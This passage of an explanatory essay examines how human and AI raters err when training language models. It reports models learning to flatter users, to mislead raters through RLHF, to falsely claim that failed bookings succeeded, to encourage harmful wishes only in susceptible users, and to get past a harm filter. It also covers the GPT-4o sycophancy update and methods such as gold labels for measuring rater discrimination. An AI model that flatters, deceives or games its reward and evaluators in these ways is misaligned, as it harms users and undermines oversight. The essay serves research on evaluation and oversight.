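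In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) reran the original code for the reading task, planning to extend the experiment to feedback from AI judges. Each model they trained gave the same letter about 98% of the time, A for some models and B for others. The starting model supplied with the code already chose B 88.5% of the time.

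Chandna and colleagues traced this to the models' inputs. The code cut each story off after its opening, at a length setting of 482 tokens. They had GPT-4o compare the cut stories with the full ones, and it classified about 86–88% of the cut versions as lacking the information needed to answer the question. Given the full stories, GPT-4o picked the right answer 92–95% of the time. The reward model received the question, the two answers and the argument, but no part of the story.

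| | Original experiment | Repaired version |
|---|---|---|
| Model in training | Opening of the story | Whole story |
| Reward model | No story | Whole story |
| Human raters | Whole story, for three minutes | No human raters |

Guessing between two answers gives 50% accuracy. The original model scored about 52% before training and about 50% after it, so it was more or less guessing throughout. It usually could not find the right answer, and the reward model could not recognise one, so almost the only way to get a higher reward was to make better arguments.

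In their repair, Chandna and colleagues gave the full story to both models. This forced them to replace Llama 2, which can take in at most 4,096 tokens, with the newer Llama 3.1. They also changed the instructions to both models, so that, for example, the model in training reasoned before giving its answer instead of afterwards. Training now raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. (Their appendix describes a training curve that runs from 36% to 70%. The size of the gain depends on which starting figure one uses, but the end point is about the same.)

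So a reward model trained on ordinary human preferences, probably with many of the biases described earlier, could still teach a model to answer correctly once both models had access to the story.

### The ablation

The repair changed several things at once. To isolate the effect of the missing story, Chandna and colleagues kept the new model and instructions but cut the stories again and hid them from the reward model. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so the missing story was enough to prevent the large improvement, even with a better model.

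The ablation conflicts with the team's statement that the reward hacking in the simulation was "entirely due to" the missing information. The team defines reward hacking as a rise in reward together with a fall in accuracy. They had reproduced this pattern with the original code, but it did not appear in the ablation, even though the story was still missing there. The older model or the older instructions must have contributed, and the team did not test which.

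The conflict matters less than it seems, because accuracy originally fell by only a couple of points and was close to the level of guessing. It also makes the absence of "reward hacking" in this sense not very reassuring, since a model whose accuracy stays at 50% while its reward rises may still be getting better at arguing for wrong answers.

Only human raters could show whether it was, and Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study. They also did not rerun the version with the task-specific reward model, although they found the same omission in its code and see no reason to expect a different outcome. Each run took about three days on eight high-end processors, and they had a small academic budget.

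They looked at the programming task only briefly. The code cut off the problem description in roughly a third of cases and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged the dense programs that raters found hard to read. In an earlier version of the re-examination, posted on the forum LessWrong in December 2025, they wrote that they would be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of the programming result. The programming result has therefore held up better than the reading result, though it is based on only ten raters.

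### The reply

In a reply included in the LessWrong version, the original team say they made the reward model flawed on purpose, because a reward model without the text represents people who don't have time to check every answer against a long text. They add that popular training software commonly cuts long inputs, and that many companies cannot afford the computing power to avoid this. They also deny inducing deception on purpose, since they never instructed the model to deceive, trained it on examples of deception or explicitly rewarded it for deceiving.

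Chandna and colleagues object that the paper never mentions these choices. An appendix lists the inputs to each stage of training, and the story is missing from the reward model's inputs. But it is also missing from the inputs listed for the model in training, which did see the story's opening, so a reader could easily take the omission for shorthand. Chandna and colleagues also point out that in the earlier work cited as a precedent, judges without the story had other help, such as a tool that checked quotations against it.

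The reply's point about intentions is reasonable, since a developer can build a reward that is easy to exploit without wanting it to be exploited. Its argument about realism is weaker, because time pressure might justify hiding the story from the reward model but not hiding most of it from the model that has to answer the question. The original paper also said its result "naturally emerges from standard, innocuous practices", but few developers would knowingly train a model on questions it could not answer.

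### An evaluation limit built into the reward model

The grader in the reading experiment could err without misjudging the evidence it had. Even an ideal reasoner who saw the answers and arguments but not the story would prefer the answer with the better argument, if good arguments accompany right answers even slightly more often than wrong ones. The reward model therefore erred because it could not check the answers against the story.

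The experiment is therefore good evidence about what training does when the grader cannot tell whether an output is correct. It is weaker evidence about ordinary rating biases, such as trust in an assertive tone, because it did not compare a biased grader with an unbiased one who had the same information.

In both the original experiment and the ablation, neither the model in training nor the reward model had the story, which complicates the lesson about evaluation limits. Nobody tested a model that had read the whole story while its grader had not. Such a model might learn to give right answers, if true claims are easier to defend, or it might learn to defend whichever answer sounds better. Research summaries often resemble this case, because the system can open the sources and the rater usually doesn't.

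The human raters were less limited than the reward model, which did not have the story. They had it but too little time to read it all, and they were wrong more than 40% of the time even before the model was trained. Arguments that had improved through training against the reward model also persuaded these raters. The raters may have been biased too, but distinguishing the effect of bias from that of limited time would require giving some of them more time.

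### The flattering update to GPT-4o

Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback can create incentives to mislead. They say this has happened in real products, but through feedback from users, which they consider importantly different from feedback from paid annotators.

The best-known case is an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and started to withdraw it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, and encouraged impulsive actions.

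The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal that had kept sycophancy in check. In its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

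This is OpenAI's early assessment of its own mistake, and the company published no experiment that removed one change at a time. Another change in the update affected how the model used its memory of past conversations, which OpenAI says can make sycophancy worse in some cases. User ratings probably contributed, but nobody outside the company can tell how much.

Before release, the new version did well on standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, and it released the version based on the users' response despite the testers' concerns. But it judged the user trial partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of signal used in training. If users overrate agreeable answers, a model trained to please them will also do well in a trial scored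 by their ratings.

Users could read all of the flattery, unlike the missing story, and some testers who saw the same kind of output had misgivings. This suggests rating bias, which is consistent with Chatbot Arena users' strong preference for answers that endorse their invalid views. But a user who rates a reply immediately cannot yet know how an impulsive decision will turn out, so part of the error came from users' inability to evaluate the output. Long-term ratings can reduce that part of the error, but they may do little about the bias if people continue to enjoy agreement.

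*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) also trained on users' reactions, using a reward model that predicted how often users would respond to a message with a "Love" reaction. Across ten past updates of the system, the predicted rates correlated with the actual ones at 0.95, and "Love" reactions were associated with users staying longer on the service. But the paper warns that this score mainly captures positive tone, and uses it only together with separate checks of helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety.

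### Training on simulated users

Before the GPT-4o episode, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) studied the same kind of training in simulation. Micah Carroll, one of its two lead authors, later co-wrote the re-examination of the reading experiment. The team started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot with safety training, and had other language models play the users and rate its replies. They then trained the chatbot on the best- and worst-rated conversations, collected new conversations with the trained version, and repeated the process.

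The experiments used four kinds of conversation, in which users talked about personal problems, booked tickets, asked whether to try something harmful or discussed politics. Within a few rounds of training, the chatbot behaved harmfully in all four. It encouraged users' destructive wishes, played down risks and agreed with extreme political views. When a booking failed, it learned to claim success or change the subject.

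In the booking conversations, users could not judge the chatbot's answers reliably because they could not see that the booking tool had returned an error. In the conversations about personal problems, the simulated users saw everything relevant and still rewarded encouragement. Williams and colleagues make a similar distinction, writing that a lack of visibility affects all users equally, while only some people would reward a chatbot for endorsing a wish that they know is harmful.

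They therefore also tested a population in which only some users rewarded harmful encouragement. Even when these users made up just 2% of the population, the chatbot learned to recognise them from descriptions of their character and encouraged only them, while giving the rest appropriate advice.

A simple calculation shows why such a small minority is enough. Suppose 2% of users approve only of encouragement and 98% approve only of a warning. If the model cannot tell the two groups apart, it does best by warning everyone, which earns 98% approval. If it can, it earns 100% by encouraging the 2% and warning the rest. The gain is only 2 percentage points, but no other behaviour scores as high, so strong enough training will tend to produce it.

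When 2% of users were susceptible, the trained chatbot scored the same as the original on public tests of sycophancy and toxicity, presumably because the test questions lacked the cues that triggered the harmful replies. Adding ordinary safety training did little to reduce the harm, even when it supplied up to 75% of the data, but it did improve the test scores.

Filtering worked better in some cases. The team had another language model remove harmful conversations before training. In the booking conversations, this stopped the chatbot from falsely claiming success. But the chatbot then learned to talk users out of booking, which got past the filter because the filter was less able to recognise it.

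These results all depend on simulated users whose responses the researchers designed. The researchers call one of their four setups unrealistic, and they claim only that some real people plausibly respond this way, not that the ratings represent real users in general. The experiment shows how such ratings affect a model in training, but not how common they are.

Williams and colleagues cited the study by Wen and colleagues as supporting evidence from real people. They called its results a conservative estimate because they expected annotators to be harder to exploit than users. After the re-examination, the reading half of that study offers much weaker support.

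### Why users and annotators err differently

User feedback differs from paid annotation mainly in how much information the model has about the rater. A user's messages reveal their opinions, mood and gullibility, and the same user then rates the reply. A paid annotator usually rates someone else's conversation. Williams and colleagues point out that the model then has no information about the annotator, so it can exploit only weaknesses that annotators have on average.

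In the calculation above, annotators who favoured encouragement would be outvoted 98 to 2 in every conversation, and a reward model trained on all the annotators' choices would learn to prefer the warning. The model could not single out the minority. But if no annotator can see that a booking failed, no majority can correct the error. Replacing users with paid annotators should therefore help more with rare biases than with failures that nobody can see.

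This advantage shrinks when annotators write the prompts themselves, as they did for some of Anthropic's early data, because their messages then reveal as much about them as a user's would.

Annotators have other advantages over users. Developers can train them, give them instructions and pay them more for correct verdicts, and annotators have no personal stake in being told that they are right. But users know what they wanted, and they may learn whether a recipe worked or a program ran. An annotator who has never met the user has to guess at these things, so some outputs are harder for annotators to evaluate than for users. OpenAI still calls users' ratings useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong.

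### How much flattery preference training adds

If annotators' preferences are hard to exploit, training on them may add little sycophancy. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* states that sycophancy often becomes more pronounced after preference training. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, checked this in three models whose developers had released a copy from each stage of training. They compared the copy trained to imitate example answers with the next copy, which was also trained on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The table gives the share of sycophantic responses before and after this preference training.

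| Test | SmolLM3 3B | OLMo 3 7B | Tülu 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up a correct answer under pressure | 53.4% → 48.0% | 60.5% → 63.8% | 50.9% → 45.1% |
| Sides with the user's stated opinion | 91.8% → 91.8% | 79.6% → 81.8% | 84.8% → 92.0% |
| Protects the user's self-image | 76.6% → 74.2% | 83.9% → 87.9% | 74.5% → 73.7% |

Preference training raised the sycophancy score in four of nine cases, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. Most of the sycophancy was present before preference training. The largest later increase came when OLMo 3's developers trained it on rewards that a program can verify, after which the rate at which it sided with users' opinions rose from 81.8% to 93.5%. Human preferences are evidently not the only source of sycophancy.

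The evidence doesn't rule out ratings as a cause of sycophancy. Yang and colleagues measured sycophancy from the models' internal activity and found that preferred answers scored higher than rejected ones in all three sets of training data. The models had also been trained earlier to imitate example answers, and much of that material came from larger commercial models that had themselves gone through preference training. Some of the flattery in the examples may therefore have come from ratings of those larger models.

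The three models are small, and their preference training used ready-made pairs of answers, whereas models in the simulations with users repeatedly tried new replies and learned which ones were rewarded. The three models therefore had less opportunity to discover answers that raters badly overrate, and a small effect in them is compatible with a large one in GPT-4o.

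## Telling the two sources apart when the right answer is known

The experiments above mostly measured raters' total error. To find out how much of that error came from misjudged evidence and how much from missing evidence, researchers need outputs whose correctness is already known.

People who collect ratings can mix outputs whose correct verdict is already known into the raters' ordinary work. This trusted verdict is called a gold label, and the raters don't see it. To label a research summary, a specialist might spend an hour comparing it with its sources and then record whether it is faithful. For some other kinds of output, researchers have published collections that are already labeled. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) contains long solutions to problems in medicine, mathematics, science, programming and the invented language Lojban. Experts confirmed that some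 solutions were correct and identified errors in others.

### Approval rates

If raters simply approve or reject each output, three numbers describe how well they do:

- The true-approval rate is the share of correct outputs that they approve.
- The false-approval rate is the share of incorrect outputs that they approve.
- Discrimination is the true-approval rate minus the false-approval rate.

When discrimination is zero, raters approve incorrect outputs at the same rate as correct ones, so their approval carries no information about correctness. High accuracy can hide this. If 90% of summaries are faithful, a rater who approves everything is right 90% of the time but has zero discrimination.

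*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) measured these rates for AI judges. On a benchmark of questions with images, GPT-5.5 gave the right verdict on 70% of other models' answers. It approved 84.4% of the correct answers and 40.2% of the incorrect ones, so its discrimination was 0.442.

Let θ be the share of outputs that are really correct and r the share that raters approve. Some approvals go to correct outputs and some to incorrect ones:

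r = true-approval rate × θ + false-approval rate × (1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives a correction for the raters' mistakes:

θ = (r − false-approval rate) / discrimination

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen described this kind of correction in 1978 for medical screening tests, which miss some cases and flag some healthy people. Choi and colleagues apply it to AI judges, and it works the same way for human raters.

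Suppose two panels rate a batch of summaries of which 60% are faithful.

| | Lenient panel | Nearly blind panel |
|---|---|---|
| True-approval rate | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| False-approval rate | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Discrimination | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Share approved, r | 75% | 58% |
| Estimate of θ | 60% | 60% |
| Estimate of θ if r is measured 2 points too high | 64% | 100% |

The lenient panel approves nearly half of the unfaithful summaries, but the correction recovers the right share: (0.75 − 0.45)/0.50 = 0.60. The nearly blind panel's raw approval rate is closer to the truth only by coincidence, because that panel would approve between 55% and 60% of any batch. The correction works for this panel too if the developer knows all the rates exactly, but overestimating r by 2 points raises the estimate from 60% to 100%. If discrimination is zero, the formula divides by zero and the ratings are consistent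 with any value of θ.

Choi and colleagues give an approximation for how uncertain the estimate is. With t for the true-approval rate and f for the false-approval rate:

variance ≈ [r(1 − r)/M + θ²t(1 − t)/n₁ + (1 − θ)²f(1 − f)/n₀] / (t − f)²

M is the number of ordinary outputs rated, and n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of correct and incorrect outputs with gold labels. With 1,000 ordinary ratings and gold labels for 200 correct and 200 incorrect outputs, the standard error is about 4 percentage points for the lenient panel and 59 for the nearly blind one. Collecting more ordinary ratings reduces only the first term.

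Even the lenient panel offers little advantage here. A specialist who checked 400 randomly chosen summaries and counted the faithful ones would get a standard error of 2.4 points without using the panel. Choi and colleagues tested 56 pairings of an AI judge with a model answering text questions. Even under ideal conditions, only six pairings would have needed fewer human labels to calibrate the judge than to check the answers directly.

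The correction also assumes that raters keep approving correct and incorrect outputs at the same rates. Those rates may change when the system does. In the reading experiment described above, training raised the raters' false-approval rate from 41% to 65%. Suppose the lenient panel's rate rises from 0.45 to 0.65 because the unfaithful summaries have become more convincing. The panel now approves 83% of the batch. A developer who still uses the old rate calculates θ = (0.83 − 0.45)/0.50 = 76% and concludes that the system has improved by 16 points, although the true share of faithful summaries is still 60%. The developer could catch the mistake by collecting new gold labels on the trained system's outputs.

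### Two explanations for low discrimination

Bias can cause low discrimination even when raters can detect errors. For example, a rater might be able to spot every error but still approve any polished summary, reject any clumsy one, and go by correctness only when the prose is ordinary. If each style makes up a third of the faithful summaries and a third of the unfaithful ones, this rater approves two-thirds of the faithful summaries and one-third of the unfaithful ones. Discrimination is then 0.33, whereas it would be 1 if the rater judged every summary by correctness.

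Quite different raters could therefore produce the nearly blind panel's rates of 0.60 and 0.55. Suppose a quarter of the faithful summaries and three-quarters of the unfaithful ones are polished. Both panels below would then have exactly those rates.

| Share approved | Panel that cannot check | Panel swayed by polish |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful, plain | 60% | 50% |
| Faithful, polished | 60% | 90% |
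| Unfaithful, plain | 55% | 25% |
| Unfaithful, polished | 55% | 65% |

The panel on the right responds to faithfulness whatever the style. It appears barely able to detect unfaithful summaries because most of them happen to be polished. Giving these raters the sources might achieve little, while teaching them to ignore polish would help a lot. The reverse would be true for the panel on the left.

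### Varying correctness and style separately

Researchers can distinguish these panels by editing the outputs so that correctness and style vary independently. They make four versions of each summary: faithful and plain, faithful and polished, unfaithful and plain, unfaithful and polished. Each rater sees only one version of each summary, so raters can't find the error by comparing versions.

The effect of correctness is the average approval of the faithful versions minus that of the unfaithful ones. The effect of polish is the average approval of the polished versions minus that of the plain ones. For the panel that cannot check, correctness raises approval by 5 percentage points and polish has no effect. For the panel swayed by polish, correctness raises approval by 25 points and polish raises it by 40.

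The four versions also show whether polish conceals errors or merely pleases people. If it raises approval equally for faithful and unfaithful summaries, raters probably give it a flat bonus. If it mainly raises approval of unfaithful ones, it may be making errors harder to notice. (When raters already approve nearly all the plain faithful summaries, though, polish has little room to raise that figure further.)

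*RM-Bench* (2024) uses a similar design to test reward models. Each item pairs a correct response with an incorrect one from the same language model, and human annotators verify which is correct. According to *Patterning in Practice* (2026), each response comes in three styles: short, detailed in plain text, and detailed with formatting such as headings and lists. Matching each version of the correct response with each version of the incorrect one gives nine pairings. A pairing is easy if the correct response has the more elaborate style and hard if the incorrect response does.

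Suppose a reward model scores a response 1 point higher for being correct and 0.8 points higher for each step up in style. Under the choice formula with beta = 1, it would favour the correct response 88% of the time on easy pairings, 73% when the styles match and 48% on hard ones. A model that ignored both style and correctness would favour the correct response 50% of the time in all three cases. The result for matching styles measures how well a judge recognises correctness, and the gap between easy and hard pairings measures how much style sways it.

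An edit that makes a summary more assertive can easily make it less faithful too, for example by changing "may reduce pain" to "reduces pain", so someone has to check every edited version against the sources again. Planted errors may also be easier to find than the errors a system makes itself.

A rater may correctly reject an output for a bad reason. For example, a rater might reject an unfaithful summary because of a harmless sentence and never notice the reversed result. With *FindTheFlaws*, researchers can test for this by comparing the error a judge reports with the one experts marked. Its programming problems include arguments that reach the right verdict on a program but misidentify what is wrong with it. Asking raters to point to the error helps researchers avoid counting such lucky verdicts as skill.

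Style can affect raters' judgments even when nobody has tried to mislead them. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers and colleagues (2024) report that longer explanations made users more confident in a model's answers even when the extra length did not make the answers more accurate. Adjusting the explanations to reflect the model's own confidence helped users tell correct answers from incorrect ones. Users still relied on the wording, which had become a better guide to accuracy. Measured discrimination therefore reflects both the group of raters and the particular system they rated.

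### Adding time, tools or expertise

A single round of this test shows what raters respond to. To find out why they respond so weakly to correctness, researchers can repeat it in ways that make errors easier to find. They might give some raters six minutes and others an hour, add the relevant passages from the sources, or bring in specialists. If raters were missing errors because they couldn't find them, correctness should now affect ratings more. The effect of polish should persist if raters simply like polish, but shrink if they were relying on it instead of checking.

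The table gives hypothetical effects on approval, in percentage points, with six minutes and then with an hour.

| Main cause of the errors | Effect of correctness | Effect of polish |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation limit, raters ignore polish | 5 → 60 | 0 → 0 |
| Evaluation limit, polish stands in for checks | 5 → 60 | 40 → 5 |
| Bias towards polish | 25 → 25 | 40 → 40 |
| Evaluation limit and bias towards polish | 5 → 40 | 40 → 40 |

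A strong effect of polish after six minutes does not prove that raters are biased, because polish may be a sensible clue to faithfulness for someone who can't check it directly. The editing removes any link between the two, but the raters may not know that. After an hour with the sources, raters can see whether the summary is faithful and no longer need the clue. If they still approve polished summaries more often, and the instructions asked only about faithfulness, the remaining effect is a bias.

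When the effect of polish on ratings shrinks, gold labels on the system's unedited outputs show whether polish was a sensible clue to quality. In the two-panel example, only 33% of polished summaries were faithful, compared with 82% of plain ones. Raters who took polish as a sign of faithfulness were therefore wrong, and if they had reason to know this, their reliance on it was also a bias. More evidence would keep that bias from distorting their ratings, but they would still have it.

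The other results are less clear than the table suggests. If the effect of correctness doesn't grow, the raters may have already had all the evidence they needed, or they may have ignored the extra evidence or failed to understand it. Screen recordings or questions about the sources can help rule out the last two explanations. Extra time also lets raters think more carefully about what they have already read, so an improvement can't be attributed to the extra evidence alone. Giving raters the decisive passage but no extra time is a cleaner test.

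No experiment described below varies correctness, style and evidence at once. Each changes what people know before they judge, so it tests only part of the table.

### Help from an unreliable assistant

In an early experiment of this kind, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues gave people a chatbot that often made mistakes (*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, 2022). One group answered exam questions on specialised subjects. Another had five minutes to answer each question about a story of around 5,000 words, which normally takes 15 to 30 minutes to read. Participants could ask the chatbot anything they liked but could not look anything up elsewhere.

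| Correct answers | Exam questions | Stories |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Chatbot alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the chatbot | 75.4% | 76.8% |

People did much better with the chatbot, so many of their unaided errors probably came from missing knowledge or too little time. They also did better than the chatbot alone, so they weren't copying all its answers. But the evidence is thin, because the results come from only four people per task, after the researchers excluded one person from each group who had far outperformed the others without help. Participants also learned the right answer after each question, which real raters do not.

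Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed the data and suggested a simpler explanation for the success on exam questions. People may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the chatbot's answers to the rest. If the person and the chatbot know different things, this approach scores higher than either would alone, even if the person can't tell a good argument from a bad one.

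Participants sent an average of 4.5 messages on exam questions they got right and 5.6 on those they got wrong, and the difference was larger in a replication. One might expect the opposite if cross-examining the chatbot had been what helped. But people may have talked longer about harder questions, which would produce the same pattern, so this doesn't prove that they deferred to the chatbot. For the stories, the length of the conversation made no difference.

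Deferring to the model when in doubt works less well as models improve, because people know fewer things that the model doesn't. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) compared people with GPT-5-mini, which was about 19 percentage points more accurate. The model was wrong and the people were right on only 8.9% of the questions.

They then showed people the model's two most likely answers, with explanations, on questions where it was least confident. Their accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the model's own 37.7%. But it rose by 17.4 points on questions the model got right and by 5.3 points, which was not statistically significant, on questions it got wrong. People mostly gained by adopting correct suggestions, and there is little sign in the study that they became better at catching mistakes.

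Accuracy can thus rise with extra help even if raters are no better at checking. To detect this, researchers have to measure accuracy separately on cases where the help points to the wrong answer. In the fact-checking experiment by Jain and colleagues, search results and quotations alone raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% on sentences where the AI fact-checker was right, and did not lower it where the fact-checker was wrong (64.0%, against 61.5% without help).

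### Research that strengthened wrong answers

Recchia and colleagues also ran two experiments with questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban. Participants were unlikely to know the answers, so they couldn't succeed just by combining their own knowledge with the model's.

In the first experiment, 192 people each answered four questions, then discussed them with GPT-3.5 and answered again. The model had been right on three of the four when asked directly, and participants knew it was right most of the time. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, still below the model's 75%. They moved towards the model's answer even when it was wrong. On average, the odds they gave to that answer then rose by a factor of about 2.2, compared with about 4.5 when the model was right.

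Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. This didn't significantly improve their accuracy overall, but they did better than the others on questions that the model got wrong. Recchia and colleagues had not planned this comparison, so it needs repeating. The result fits the idea that people had been giving too little thought to the alternative, a bias that a reminder can reduce. But the arguments may also have contained information that participants would not otherwise have found.

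In the second experiment, people had far more opportunity to check the answers. The 106 freelancers read GPT-4's answers to 48 questions and then spent about 20 minutes researching each question online. GPT-4 was again right 75% of the time. Half of the freelancers also received a list of AI-written questions to look into.

Neither group did better than GPT-4. Participants without the list were right 74% of the time and those with it 73%. Experts thought only about 40% of the suggested questions were likely to help, which may be why the list didn't improve accuracy. Ten other people researched the questions without seeing any AI answers and were right 73% of the time. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people in the main experiment.

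Participants rated GPT-4's answers as more likely to be correct after their research than before it, even when the answers were wrong. This also happened among the 39 people in a later round who could earn $15 for each correct answer.

Missing evidence alone can't explain this. Suppose an ideal reasoner gives each AI answer a 75% chance of being right and knows that a search finds supporting evidence for 90% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones. Finding support raises the probability to 84%, and finding none lowers it to 38%. Even though the search finds support for half of the wrong answers, the average probability the reasoner gives to wrong answers falls from 75% to 61%.

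This holds for any such numbers. Let p be the reasoner's probability that an answer is right before the search, and q the probability after it. Over all answers, the average of q is p. Among the right answers, the average is E[q²]/p, which is at least p. The average among the wrong answers is therefore at most p. More evidence may raise an ideal reasoner's probability for a particular wrong answer, but it can't raise the average over all wrong answers.

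The participants must therefore have overestimated how much their findings supported the AI's answer. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes. A participant may have confirmed one harmless claim in GPT-4's explanation and then trusted its conclusion more. This is a rating bias if people had reason to know that such a search is weak evidence. But if the questions were misleading in a way nobody could have anticipated, even an ideal reasoner might have misjudged what a search would turn up.

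A comparison with people who researched the same questions without seeing GPT-4's answer would help. If they also moved towards the wrong answers, the problem would be the questions or the websites. The group of ten could have provided this comparison, but it was small, and Recchia and colleagues report only its overall accuracy.

### Rating after the consequences

When raters lack evidence because an output's results aren't known yet, researchers can show them the results and ask them to rate it again. Liang and colleagues did this with 200 people in a version of the simulated shop described earlier. Each person needed a product that met a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, but could learn about the products only from a chatbot. After deciding whether to buy, they rated the chatbot from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, and everyone rated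 the chatbot again.

The researchers trained one chatbot on ratings that simulated customers gave immediately, and another on ratings they gave after seeing a simulated outcome.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| First rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Second rating | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share of buyers who regretted the purchase | 64% | 23% |

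The two chatbots' first ratings were almost the same, although one chatbot was much more useful than the other. Only the evidence changed between the first and second ratings, while the people, the conversation and the chatbot's wording stayed the same. The drop of 1.09 points for the chatbot trained on immediate ratings is therefore a fairly direct sign of an evaluation limit. The drop probably understates how much the outcome mattered to buyers, because the averages include people who bought nothing and learned nothing new.

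Learning the outcome can also bias ratings. Someone who has just bought the wrong television may mark down even advice that was sensible given the information the chatbot had. In this experiment the chatbot had access to the products' features, so it could usually have avoided giving false reassurance. In medicine or investment, good advice often turns out badly, so people who rate it after learning the outcome could mark it down because of bad luck.

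The change in ratings doesn't show how much bias was left, because satisfaction runs from 1 to 5 and utility from −1 to 1. You cannot directly compare a rating of 2.65 with a utility of −0.16. To measure the remaining bias, the researchers could have given one group a charming chatbot and another group a blunt one, with the same facts and the same outcome. Any difference between the groups' second ratings would come from style.

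Customers' first ratings of the chatbot trained on immediate ratings did not correlate significantly with true utility, but first ratings of the other chatbot did. Customers of both chatbots gave these ratings before seeing the outcome. The other chatbot's answers were more truthful, so its customers knew more about the products, and their satisfaction better predicted what they would get.

### What agreement between raters shows

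Raters agree whenever they respond to the same thing, even if it is unrelated to correctness. Agreement among many raters is therefore not a reliable substitute for gold labels, even though gold labels are expensive.

Suppose half of all summaries are polished, and polish is unrelated to faithfulness. If every rater approves the polished summaries and rejects the plain ones, they agree on every summary but have a discrimination of zero. If instead each rater is right about 80% of summaries and makes mistakes independently, any two raters agree only 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), but their verdicts are far more useful.

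Agreement among raters doesn't show which source of error is causing their mistakes either. Raters who prefer polish and raters who judge by polish because they can't open the sources will give the same verdicts, so agreement will be equally high within both groups. High agreement does show that random error is small, since independent mistakes would make raters disagree. When a question has only one right answer, disagreement proves that at least one rater is wrong.

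Bowman and colleagues combined the answers of the four people in each group by multiplying the probabilities they gave. If four people independently give the same answer to a four-option question an 80% chance, multiplying makes it more than 99.9% likely. When the combined confidence was at its maximum of 99%, the answer was right 88% of the time for the stories and 81% for the exam questions. The participants had all consulted the same chatbot, so their answers were not four separate pieces of evidence.

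A majority vote still helps when people's mistakes differ. When Jain and colleagues took the majority verdict on each sentence in their first round, accuracy rose from 75.1% to 80.6%, but the majority was wrong on almost one sentence in five.

Gold labels often depend on agreement too, in this case among experts. If the experts' mistakes are independent of the raters' mistakes, the raters look worse than they are. Suppose half of the summaries are faithful and 10% of the gold labels are wrong at random. The lenient panel's measured approval rates become 0.90 and 0.50 instead of 0.95 and 0.45, and its measured discrimination falls from 0.50 to 0.40. If the same polish misleads both experts and raters, the labels contain the raters' mistakes and the raters look better than they are.

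Removing disputed cases makes the labels more trustworthy but may leave out the hardest questions. In *FindTheFlaws*, experts judged only 222 of the 319 adversarially chosen medical items to be unambiguous and ready to use, and the evaluations exclude the other 97.

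## Telling them apart when nobody knows the right answer

In the tests above, gold labels identify the correct outputs and define what "correct" means. Without them, a developer has only the ratings and some assumptions about the raters.

### Different values, same ratings

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that nobody can work out a person's values from behaviour alone. It models a person as a reward function R, which represents what the person values, and a "planner" p, which turns those values into behaviour. The planner includes biases, limited reasoning and false beliefs, so it covers both rater bias and raters' inability to evaluate some outputs. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, p(R).

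The proof is to define a planner that produces the observed behaviour whatever values it is given, so any values paired with that planner fit the evidence perfectly. Watching the person for longer doesn't help, because the theorem holds even if the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation.

Suppose a rater scores four research summaries, and three observers explain the ratings differently.

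| Summary | Rating | Worth if polish misleads the rater | Worth if the rater values polish | Worth if the rater gets everything backwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful, polished | 8.5 | 7 | 8.5 | 1.5 |
| Faithful, plain | 7 | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| Unfaithful, polished | 5.5 | 4 | 5.5 | 4.5 |
| Unfaithful, plain | 4 | 4 | 4 | 6 |

The first observer thinks the rater cares only about faithfulness and adds 1.5 points for polish by mistake. The second thinks the rater also values polish and makes no mistakes. The third thinks the rater prefers clumsy, unfaithful summaries and always gives a score of 10 minus the summary's worth. All three predict the same ratings. Varying faithfulness and polish separately would confirm that polish adds 1.5 points, but it would not show whether the rater actually values polish.

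*Strong implication of preference uncertainty* points out that two physical theories that always make the same predictions are interchangeable in practice. But the choice among the three explanations of the rater matters in practice, because a developer who believed the first would remove the effect of polish, while one who believed the second would keep it.

Scientists often choose the simplest of such explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates it, and show that some absurd explanations are among the simplest, such as that the person values nothing and just behaves this way, or that they value doing exactly what they do. Any explanation has to contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour, and these contain hardly anything else. Reversing both the values and the planner, as the third observer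 does, barely lengthens the program.

A sensible explanation probably needs a longer program because it has to specify how strong each bias is and when it applies. For example, irrelevant numbers seem to influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that the sensible explanation is longer, but the reversed values are enough to show that simplicity can't identify the right explanation.

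### Assumptions that restore an answer

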